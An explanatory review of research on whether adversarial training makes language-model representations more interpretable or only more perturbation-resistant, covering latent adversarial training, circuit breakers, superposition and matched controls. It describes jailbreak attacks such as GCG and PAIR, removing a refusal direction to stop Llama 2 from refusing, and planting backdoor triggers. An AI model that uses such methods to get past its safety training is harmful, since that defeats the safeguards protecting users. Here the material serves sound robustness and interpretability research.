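# Telling concept-like representations apart from merely perturbation-resistant ones in language models

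## What makes a representation concept-like, and what makes it hard to perturb

Adversarial training is a method of making a neural network harder to mislead. An algorithm searches for small changes to the network's input, or to the numbers it computes from that input, that cause large errors. Developers then train the network to answer correctly despite these changes. Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their developers use the method mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out answers that safety training should have prevented.

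Some researchers claim that adversarial training makes a model harder to disturb and also brings its internal representations closer to the concepts people use. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. A model can become harder to disturb without becoming easier to understand, so the two claims need separate tests. Direct evidence on representations is limited and comes from small or older models, mainly GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B.

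### Activations, directions and norms

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer and token, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the activation. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, this vector has about four thousand entries. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token, called the residual stream.

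A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives the idea as a formula:

$$h(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here *h(x)* is the activation for input *x*, each *a* is a direction, and each *z(x)* measures how strongly the matching feature is present. Only a few of the *z* values are nonzero on any one input. Each *z* is a kind of definition, because it determines when the model uses the matching direction. There may be more features than entries in *h(x)*, which researchers call superposition.

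Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples to this hypothesis, including language models that represent the days of the week around a circle. They also argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. Features with the same name in two models may therefore not be the same feature, which matters when comparing the models.

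The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose an activation has two entries, (4, 3), so its norm is 5. Let the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1, stand for "this request is harmful". The activation's score along that direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever this score exceeds 2.8. Adding the perturbation (−1.2, −1.6), which has norm 2, moves the activation to (2.8, 1.4) and lowers the score to 2.8, which ends the refusal. Adding (1.6, −1.2), which also has norm 2, leaves the score at 4.8, so the model still refuses.

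### Resistance as a distance

The minimum perturbation norm is the length of the smallest change to an activation that changes a stated behaviour. In the example it is 2. The definition comes from work on image classifiers: Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined the robustness of a classifier at a point as

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x+r)\neq k(x)$$

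where *k* is the label that the classifier assigns. If the boundary between labels is flat, the shortest route to it is the perpendicular, which is how the perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) arises above. A real network has curved boundaries. DeepFool therefore replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. The result is a perturbation that works, with no guarantee that a shorter one does not exist, so every such estimate is an upper limit on the true distance. The choice of search matters a good deal: an older and cruder method, the fast gradient sign method, gave average distances about five times as large as DeepFool's.

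Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors also divided the distance by the norm of the input, and the same precaution applies to activations. If training doubled every activation and the cut-off, the distance in the example would grow from 2 to 4, but its ratio to the activation's norm would stay at 0.4. A behaviour is perturbation-resistant when it changes only under a comparatively large perturbation, and the experimenter has to state the behaviour, the layer and the scale. If the behaviour changes by degrees, the experimenter also has to choose a threshold. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines a safety margin as the largest change to a model's final hidden state that keeps the shift in next-token probabilities acceptably small.

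Adversarial training enlarges such distances through two nested optimisations. Write *E(x)* for the token embeddings (the vectors with which the model first represents its tokens), *F* for the layers up to a chosen hidden layer, *G* for the remaining layers, θ for the model's weights and *y* for the desired output. The loss 𝓛 is a number that grows as the output departs from *y*. Embedding-space adversarial training solves

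$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(G_\theta(F_\theta(E(x_i)+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

and latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(G_\theta(F_\theta(E(x_i))+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write the ordinary and latent adversarial training objectives in the same form. The only difference is that the ordinary objective adds the perturbation δ before the early layers, while the latent objective adds it after them. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturb the token embeddings and apply the limit ε to each token's embedding separately.

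The inner maximisation starts from some perturbation, moves it a little in the direction that raises the loss, shortens it if its norm exceeds ε, and repeats. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. In many language-model versions, the inner search tries to make a specific harmful answer more likely, instead of only making the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this targeted LAT in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

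In the two-number example, a budget of ε = 1 can lower the score from 4.8 to 3.8, and the model still refuses. A budget of 2.5 lowers it to 2.3, and the model no longer refuses. The outer step might then raise the unperturbed score to 5.8, so that the same push leaves 3.3, making the model more resistant. But neither formula depends on what the direction represents, so the arithmetic would be the same if the direction marked requests whose third word has an even number of letters.

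### Concept-likeness as a claim about content

A representation is concept-like when some human concept describes both what activates it and what it does. Four tests make this checkable.

A person must be able to name a concept-like representation. To name a feature, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most and find a description that covers them. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known case, a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Because people readily find a pattern in a short list of examples, the name alone must also let someone predict which unseen inputs will activate the feature. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the ideal as close to a one-to-one match, in which each feature encodes a single concept and a few features are enough to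 capture any given concept.

The concept must also be simple to read out of the activation, for instance with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations. If the probe fails, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling white stones from black ones, but 99% at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. The activations did encode the board in a simple form, but by whose stones they were instead of by color.

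Finally, changing the representation must have the effect its name suggests. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a gender direction by averaging the activation differences between at least thirty matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". When they rotated an activation in Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, by 20 degrees towards the feminine end, the model continued a neutral opening about having met someone by writing about a girl and her earrings. They add that such steering, though easy to interpret, does not establish that the direction is a feature of the model.

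Reading a feature from an activation and changing that feature are different tests. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it out can be almost perpendicular. For example, the probe (1, 10) reads the value 1 from the activation (1, 0), although the two vectors are about 84 degrees apart. The mismatch depends on long vectors, and it disappears if the representation and probe vectors must both have norms close to 1. Without that restriction, an experimenter cannot infer from a successful probe which way to push the activation to change the feature.

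### Four combinations

Concept-likeness is thus a claim about content, and perturbation resistance a claim about distance. Neither implies the other, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Resistant: changes only under a comparatively large perturbation | Fragile: changes under a small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept-like** | Regions of activation space that seem to group prompts by meaning, within which small pushes hardly alter the output (a candidate) | Labelled sparse autoencoder features that one changed token can switch on or off |
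| **Not concept-like** | An arbitrary set of token strings stored with a large margin (a constructed case; backdoors come closest) | The imperceptible pixel change that turns a "whale" into a "turtle" for an image classifier |

The stored strings matter most for judging adversarial training. For example, eight unrelated sentences might score 12.8 on a direction where the cut-off is 2.8 and everything else scores near zero. The minimum perturbation norm would be 10, five times that of the refusal above, yet no concept covers the eight sentences. Casper and colleagues created something similar when they planted eight trojans (backdoors) in a text classifier, each by inserting one mislabelled example into the training data 250 times. A person who has seen one of these triggers can describe it only by repeating its text, and a list of all eight would not help anyone predict a ninth.

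Robustness training does not reliably remove planted behaviours. Casper and colleagues found configurations in which adversarial training, in either embedding space or latent space, made a language model more susceptible to its trojan. But Sheshadri and colleagues later reported that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively than their baseline, without knowledge of the trigger. Casper's team did not measure how large a perturbation the planted behaviours withstand, so it remains hypothetical that they withstand large ones.

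There is firmer support for the opposite case, a representation that is concept-like but fragile. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries, called features, in a large learned dictionary, and people attach labels to those features. Li and colleagues perturbed inputs by replacing or appending a single token. In one example, replacing a token doubled the overlap between a sentence's most active SAE features and those of an unrelated sentence. The language model's own activations hardly changed, however, so the weakness may lie more in the dictionary and its labels than in the model.

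Refusal in Llama 2 7B is an example from a model. Abbas and colleagues took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then removed the activations' component along that direction throughout the network (directional ablation). After this, the original chat model refused only about 20% of 520 test requests. They did not report the length of the removed component, and they acknowledge uncertainty about the direction's exact meaning, so the example fits its place in the table only loosely.

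The stable regions described by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* are the best candidates for representations that are both concept-like and hard to perturb. They moved an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured how far the output shifted at each step. Between dissimilar prompts, the output stayed almost constant at first, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. Between similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", it changed at a steady rate, which they took as a sign that both prompts lay in the same region. The close comparison covers only three pairs of each kind in a model with half a billion parameters, and the contrast shrank in larger models of the same family. No one tried to name a region and predict its members.

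Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that activations in six language models withstood small pushes, but less well along nameable directions such as gender or wealth than along mixtures of two such directions. The effect is modest. They summarise it in an exponent *p*, which equals 2 when mixtures have no extra resistance. Random directions gave about 2.0, and directions built from contrasting prompts had a median of 2.3. By their formula, a *p* of 2.3 means that an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go roughly 5% further, measured by the sine of the rotation angle, before the output shifts. The models showed this difference without any special robustness training. Training that makes a model more resistant by the same amount in every direction need not make its concepts stand out more clearly.

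In the DeepFool experiments, a small perturbation made an image classifier label a whale as a turtle. On average, the perturbation needed to fool one classifier, GoogLeNet, was about 0.2% of the image's norm. Language models may have directions comparable to these perturbations. In preliminary trials, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

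Given an adversarially trained model and a matched control, the task is to decide whether concept-likeness or resistance to perturbation changed. The control is trained from the same checkpoint on the same data, but without the adversary. Abbas and colleagues' result shows why this takes more than one measurement. They ranked the directions along which activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by how much of the variation each explains. The top two explained about 74% in the model trained with LAT and 54% in the original chat model, which is not a matched control because it had no comparable extra training. These percentages measure how concentrated the difference is in a few directions. Showing a gain in concept-likeness would require evidence that the name "refusal" predicts activity on new prompts better than before, while a gain in resistance would mean that it takes a larger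 perturbation to stop the model from refusing.

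## Why robust models were expected to be more legible, and where that reasoning fails

The expectation that adversarial training makes a network easier to understand comes from image classification. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how strongly each pixel of an image affects a classifier's loss. The influential pixels matched the parts of the image that people find salient much better in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

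Tsipras and colleagues explained this with an invented classification task in which the label is +1 or −1. One input feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted towards the label by a small amount, say 0.04. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the average. An adversary who can move every feature by 0.08 can shift that average from +0.04 to −0.04, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A change of that size barely affects the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart, so adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on it and is right 95% of the time. They call the strong feature robust and the weak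 ones non-robust.

Nothing in this task makes the robust feature more meaningful than the others. The link to human perception comes from an added premise, that people also ignore small changes to pixels. A network trained to ignore the same changes has more in common with human vision, so it should rely on features that people use.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found more direct evidence in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its activation, at the last layer before the output, came close to that of a second, unrelated photograph. The adjusted image still looked like the first photograph when they used a standard network, but came to resemble the second when they used an adversarially trained one. They also adjusted images to maximise a single entry of the activation. In the robust network, this produced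 recognisable patterns, and the same concept appeared whichever image they started from. It also appeared in the real test images that activated the entry most. This last check resembles testing whether a feature's name predicts when it is active, and is good evidence for concept-likeness in these image networks.

Engstrom and colleagues explicitly state the condition that the developer must choose perturbations that people are robust to. A person can see that a slightly altered photograph still shows a whale. Embedding-space and latent adversarial training perturb vectors inside a language model, and most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any word that a reader could compare with the original. People have no habit of ignoring such changes that the training could copy, so the premise of the argument for images has no obvious counterpart here.

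Even among image models, the link is weak. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 models with different architectures and training methods. They scored each model on 106 benchmarks from the Brain-Score library. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from primate visual cortex, behavioural ones compare its responses with those of people, and engineering ones test its performance on distorted or unfamiliar images. They also measured each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at three small attack sizes.

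Average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack. Behavioural scores explained at most 7.1%, and the correlation was statistically significant only for the weakest attack. Engineering scores explained up to 27%, but some of those benchmarks measure tolerance of distortions, so the correlation is partly between two kinds of robustness. Individual benchmarks varied widely. The best predictors tested how models use texture and shape, for example whether a model goes by an object's shape when its texture suggests something else. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under the two stronger attacks.

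This is a correlation across models that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training. Resembling a visual cortex is also different from having features that a person can name. But the result is evidence against using robustness as a proxy for human-likeness.

### Direction as well as distance

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) tries to explain why some robust image models have readable gradients and others do not. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. A small step along the surface turns one plausible image into another, such as a bird with a slightly longer wing, while a small step off it adds speckle that no photograph would contain.

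For a model output *f*, an image *x* and random noise *u*, Srinivas and colleagues compare how much the output moves under the off-surface part of the noise with how much it moves under all of it:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

A low ρ means that the model is more robust off the surface than along it. For very small noise, the change in output is the dot product of the noise with the gradient ∇*f*, the vector that records how fast the output changes with each input entry. Averaging over noise of equal strength in every direction gives

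$$\rho \approx \frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

which is the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. So a model is robust in this relative sense exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the surface, and a gradient along the surface looks like a plausible change to the image.

An example shows how this differs from how large a perturbation the model resists. Suppose the label changes when a linear output falls by 5, and each gradient has two components, the first along the surface and the second off it.

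| Classifier | Gradient | Smallest push that changes the label | Share of squared gradient off the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | 1.00 | 64% |
| Less sensitive in every direction | (1.5, 2) | 2.00 | 64% |
| Less sensitive off the surface only | (3, 1) | 1.58 | 10% |

The classifier with gradient (1.5, 2) resists the largest push, but its gradient points in the same direction as the original's and is no easier to read. Only the classifier with gradient (3, 1) is easier to read than the original, although it is less resistant than the (1.5, 2) classifier.

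Adversarial training does not distinguish between these directions, so it is not obvious why it should favour the legible outcome. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the rest of the training objective makes the difference, because the classifier must stay sensitive along the surface to tell the classes apart but can lose sensitivity off the surface and still do so. They acknowledge that they have not proved this rigorously.

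Their experiments on a small image network, ResNet-18, partly support the argument. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder and measured legibility by how closely a classifier's gradients resembled the output of an image-generating model trained on the same kind of data. As they strengthened the robustness training, the networks first lost sensitivity off the surface while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients became more legible. With still stronger training, the networks also lost sensitivity along the surface, accuracy dropped steeply, and legibility declined. Because legibility peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, comparing one robust model with one standard model could show a gain or a loss, depending on how robust the first model is.

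Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, give a way to report the two quantities separately. The gain is a representation's average squared sensitivity over a chosen set of directions. The shape is how that sensitivity is distributed across the directions, calculated by dividing by the total. In the table, making the classifier less sensitive in every direction cuts the gain to a quarter and leaves the shape unchanged. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani report that standard and robust training can give different results on such measures in image networks. They also point out that two representations can be similar by the usual activation-comparison methods and still respond differently to small changes in the input.

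The minimum perturbation norm describes a language model's sensitivity only in the direction where the smallest change succeeds as an attack. It cannot show whether the model has become less sensitive to all changes or only to meaningless ones. To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter would also need an estimate of where natural activations lie, as Srinivas and colleagues did for images.

### Interference between overlapping features

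A second line of reasoning starts from superposition, and it applies to any network that stores features as directions. The simplest version uses a toy network that compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter activation *h* and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. The vector *b* adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If most features are absent from most inputs, the trained network stores more features than *h* has entries, and their directions have to overlap.

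Suppose that 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared dot products of any one direction with all 100 add up to 100/20 = 5. The direction's product with itself accounts for 1, so the other 99 squared products add up to 4 and average about 0.04, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.2 with each direction. When the network reads off one feature, it also picks up about a fifth of every other feature that is present, with either sign, which is called interference. On ordinary inputs only a few features are present, their contributions partly cancel, and a negative *b* can filter out what remains.

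An attacker can make the contributions add up. Ignoring *b* and the ReLU, a perturbation of length 0.1 aimed only at the target feature moves its reading by 0.1. If the attacker spreads the same length over all 100 features in proportion to their overlap with the target, the reading moves by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. Four fifths of this perturbation's squared length goes into features unrelated to the target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this is why adversarial changes to images look like noise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes attacks to the same mechanism, with experiments on public datasets and synthetic models.

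If attacks work through overlap between features, training against them should reduce that overlap. A neuron or direction could then respond to one feature instead of several, which should make it easier to label.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the connection between feature overlap and vulnerability to attack. As superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input norm. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input norm, which they considered unreasonable. They noted that their account would predict that robust models are more interpretable, but were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks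 it explains.

Gorton and Lewis tested both whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable and whether training for robustness reduces superposition, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data that differed in how often features appeared. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given level of sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In one comparison, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

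Two of Gorton and Lewis's observations do not fit a simple rule that less overlap means more resistance. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, although the networks were still in superposition. The robust networks were also often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. They conjecture that the pattern of overlap matters as well as its amount.

Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence from real networks, whose true features are unknown and so can't be counted. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 models that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and could not think of another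 change that would lower the error. But the error might also be lower because the robust networks' activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not any of those directions corresponds to a concept.

They also found that a strong attack on an input not tested for robustness can activate many more autoencoder features than a clean image does. In the last block of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351. This supports the idea that attacks work by disturbing many features at once, but it doesn't directly show whether a robust network's features are easier to name. The closest experiment on a language model used GPT-2 Small.

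Even if features overlap less, they may not be easier to label. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but decided against it because a model that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, might discover an important chemical structure that no one yet understands. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Under that definition, reducing superposition would give a clearer view of the network's features, but some of them might match no human concept.

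### What the toy network discards

Robust training can reduce superposition either by rearranging the same features so that they interfere less or by storing fewer features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, finds that the toy networks store fewer features.

Elimadi uses the same network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features, 20 dimensions and an attack of 10% of the average input norm. In the main experiment, he multiplies the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and calls these features robust. He multiplies the values of the other 70 by 0.2 and calls them non-robust. He counts a feature as dropped when the length of its column in *W* falls below 0.01. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and kept all 30 robust ones. The standard network dropped none at the two highest sparsity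 levels.

At the highest of the four levels, each feature is present in 10% of inputs. A feature that is present has a value between 0.9 and 1 before scaling, so a strong feature ends up at about 5.7 and a weak one at about 0.19. A typical input contains three strong features and seven weak ones. The average input norm is a little over 9, which allows the attack a length of about 0.9. All seven weak features together have a length of only about 0.5, so the attacker can erase every weak feature in the input, or make an absent one look several times stronger than it ever is. A network that has to rebuild the input under attack can ignore the weak features, because dropping them adds only about 0.25 to a squared error measured on inputs whose squared norm averages nearly 100.

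The non-robust features in this experiment are thus the small ones, and Elimadi set the sizes by hand. The features are random numbers with no meaning, so the result cannot show that robust training favours meaningful features. The network would drop a small feature even if that feature marked harmful requests. Elimadi describes his division into robust and non-robust features as an approximation, which he adopted because a toy network that rebuilds its input is much simpler than a classifier of real data.

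Elimadi measures superposition as the sum of the squared entries of *W* divided by the number of dimensions. Removing a column lowers that sum unless the remaining columns grow to compensate, so finding that a model drops features is nearly the same as finding that its superposition falls. Features still overlap after 70 are dropped, because the remaining 30 have to share 20 dimensions. Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes a real robust model more interpretable.

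The mechanism also has limits. Elimadi chose his four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features than standard training. At low sparsity both kinds of network drop most features, and at very high sparsity both keep them all. The toy network also learns its features under attack from the beginning, whereas Llama 2 7B had already learned its features before Abbas and colleagues' latent adversarial training began. A short period of extra training may change how the model uses features without removing any.

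### Counting features in real networks

If dropping features were the general rule, robust networks should always contain fewer of them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this in image networks, using a measure that does not require knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, add up how strongly each of its features is active over many inputs, and divide by the total to get that feature's share *p*. Then they compute

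$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}$$

*H(p)* is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when all the shares are equal, and *F* is the effective number of features. If four features each have a share of 0.25, *F* is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, *F* falls to about 2.6 because the three weaker features count for less. The measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons in the layer, and a value above 1 means the features must overlap. On 100 toy networks where superposition could be measured directly, the autoencoder-based estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the direct measurement.

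Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes on standard image datasets, with attacks of increasing strength. On two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it reduced the number by up to 60%, with the largest falls in early layers. The effect also depended on network size, as networks with only 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. The researchers call the combination of a simple task and a large network "abundance", and that of a hard task and a small network "scarcity". In their interpretation, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to prune features.

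The two regimes do not explain every result. In some cases, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features, but stronger training reduced it below the starting point. Some two-class networks also had fewer features than three-class ones, contrary to the expected pattern. The feature counts depend on the autoencoder's size and settings, so comparisons are meaningful only when these are the same.

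The ResNet-18 results may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's findings, despite an apparent conflict. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Bereska and colleagues found that early layers lost up to half their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in more robust ResNet-18 models, but theirs were trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A harder task would push the same type of network towards scarcity. The two teams also used different indirect measures, a feature count and a reconstruction error, which need not move together.

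This gives no clear prediction for language models. Predicting text is hard, which suggests scarcity, but a model with billions of weights has a lot of capacity, which suggests abundance. Bereska and colleagues list language models of that size among the cases still to test.

Counting features cannot settle whether a network is legible, because *F* depends only on how activity is divided among features. A network that replaced 50 nameable features with 50 equally active but unnameable ones would have the same *F*. Bereska and colleagues note that earlier work found robust image networks more interpretable. If this came only from having fewer features, networks that gain features should not benefit. They suggest that such networks may swap obscure shortcuts for richer features closer to human concepts, or that only networks that lose features may benefit. They write that deciding between these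 explanations requires interpretability metrics that their framework does not include.

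## Preparing matched models and measuring how large a push changes behaviour

An interpretability metric can show an effect of adversarial training only if the compared models differ in little else. The comparison therefore needs a robust model, control models, and a measurement confirming that the robust model is harder to disturb. Most well-documented robust language models started as open chat models from 2023 and 2024 with about two to eight billion weights.

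### Robust models and how to obtain them

In the original, untargeted form of LAT, the inner search looks only for perturbations that raise the loss on the desired answer. Casper and colleagues applied it to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Before applying it, they fine-tuned the public model (continued its training) on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted eight triggers that made it print a nonsense string. They then trained on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing the residual stream. Comparing the final model with the public Llama 2 would mix the effects of the two stages.

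Targeted LAT, which perturbs activations to make a specific harmful answer more likely, is the easiest to study because Sheshadri and colleagues have released a robust Llama 3 8B on Hugging Face. They perturbed several layers at once, each with its own norm limit, because this usually worked better than perturbing one. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to limit side effects. Their Llama 3 training perturbed the token embeddings as well as the hidden layers, so comparing the model with an unattacked control shows the combined effect of both.

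Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed only the embeddings. Their loss makes a safe answer more likely and a harmful one less likely while the perturbation is in place. They set the limit on the perturbation's size at 5% to 10% of the average length of a model's embeddings. By their count, an attack made of real tokens took about 128 times as many passes through the network as an embedding attack. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for working with embeddings, that gradient methods find these perturbations quickly.

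In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replaced adversarial training's inner search for a perturbation with a fixed rule. Every four training steps, they computed the average activation on 32 harmful requests minus the average on 32 harmless ones. On randomly chosen harmful training examples, they removed the activations' component along the direction of this difference at every layer and trained the model to refuse anyway. This perturbation has no norm limit, because it removes the whole component whatever its length.

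Circuit breakers make a model robust with no inner attack at all. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of a model against the original, using two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}}\rVert_2$$

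The rerouting loss applies to harmful text and is lowest when the copy's activation is at a right angle to the original's or points away from it. The retain loss applies to ordinary text and keeps the copy's activations close to the original's. After 150 training steps, the average success rate of ten types of attack on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. These models are a useful comparison because they became robust without being trained against an adversary. If they show the same change in representations as a LAT model, the adversary is not needed to explain the change.

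A more recent defence also trains on simulated attacks but leaves the language model unchanged. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) take activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and add directions that tend to make it comply. They then train a small separate network to push such activations back towards refusal while the model runs, which kept attack success mostly below 5% on three models. On a given text, every activation before the first corrected layer is identical to the original model's, so those layers cannot have become more concept-like, however robust the whole system is.

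| Method | What training perturbs | Models | Released with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT (Casper and colleagues) | Residual stream at layer 4 of 32 | Llama 2 7B | Code |
| Targeted LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Prompt tokens at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, in combination with embeddings | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Code and weights |
| Continuous embedding attacks (Xhonneux and colleagues) | Token embeddings | Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Llama 2 7B | Code |
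| Refusal-feature training (Yu and colleagues) | The refusal direction, at every layer | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | Pseudocode |
| Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues) | Nothing | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Code |

A robust model's matched control has to start from the same checkpoint and be trained on the same data in the same order, so in most cases an experimenter will have to train both models rather than download a robust one.

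### Control models

The simplest comparison is with the starting checkpoint, but it combines any effect of the adversary with the effects of the extra data and training steps. A difference from the checkpoint is therefore not evidence that the adversary changed anything.

A matched control removes that ambiguity. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with their method but left out the attacks, the model became no more robust. Yu and colleagues found much the same for Llama 3 8B with ordinary refusal training, which is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt, succeeded 27.1% of the time before the refusal training and 28.3% after it.

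But in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, most of the gain in robustness to GCG came from refusal training alone, which cut the attack's success on Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 3.9%. Adding the adversaries lowered it further to 0.9%. One likely reason is that their refusal training also made harmful answers explicitly less likely, whereas Yu's team trained only on the refusals. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the same refusal training raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, and only the adversarially trained model improved, to 3.3%. So the share of robustness due to the adversary depends on both the loss used to train the control and the attack.

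Another control replaces the adversary's perturbations with random ones of the same norm. This tests whether any disturbance during training would have the same effect, since noise alone can smooth a network's responses. Casper and colleagues found that LAT at the best layer usually gave a better combination of ordinary performance and robustness than random perturbations did. Under some settings, however, both random and adversarial perturbations made a planted trigger in Llama 2 harder to remove.

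Training at several strengths reduces the risk of basing a conclusion on one unrepresentative model. Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned seven Gemma models with perturbation limits from 0.00125 to 0.3, and also varied another training setting. Some of the models became robust but lost all usefulness, while others ended up less robust than the original. Several strengths are also needed because legibility may peak at moderate robustness, as it did in Srinivas and colleagues' image network.

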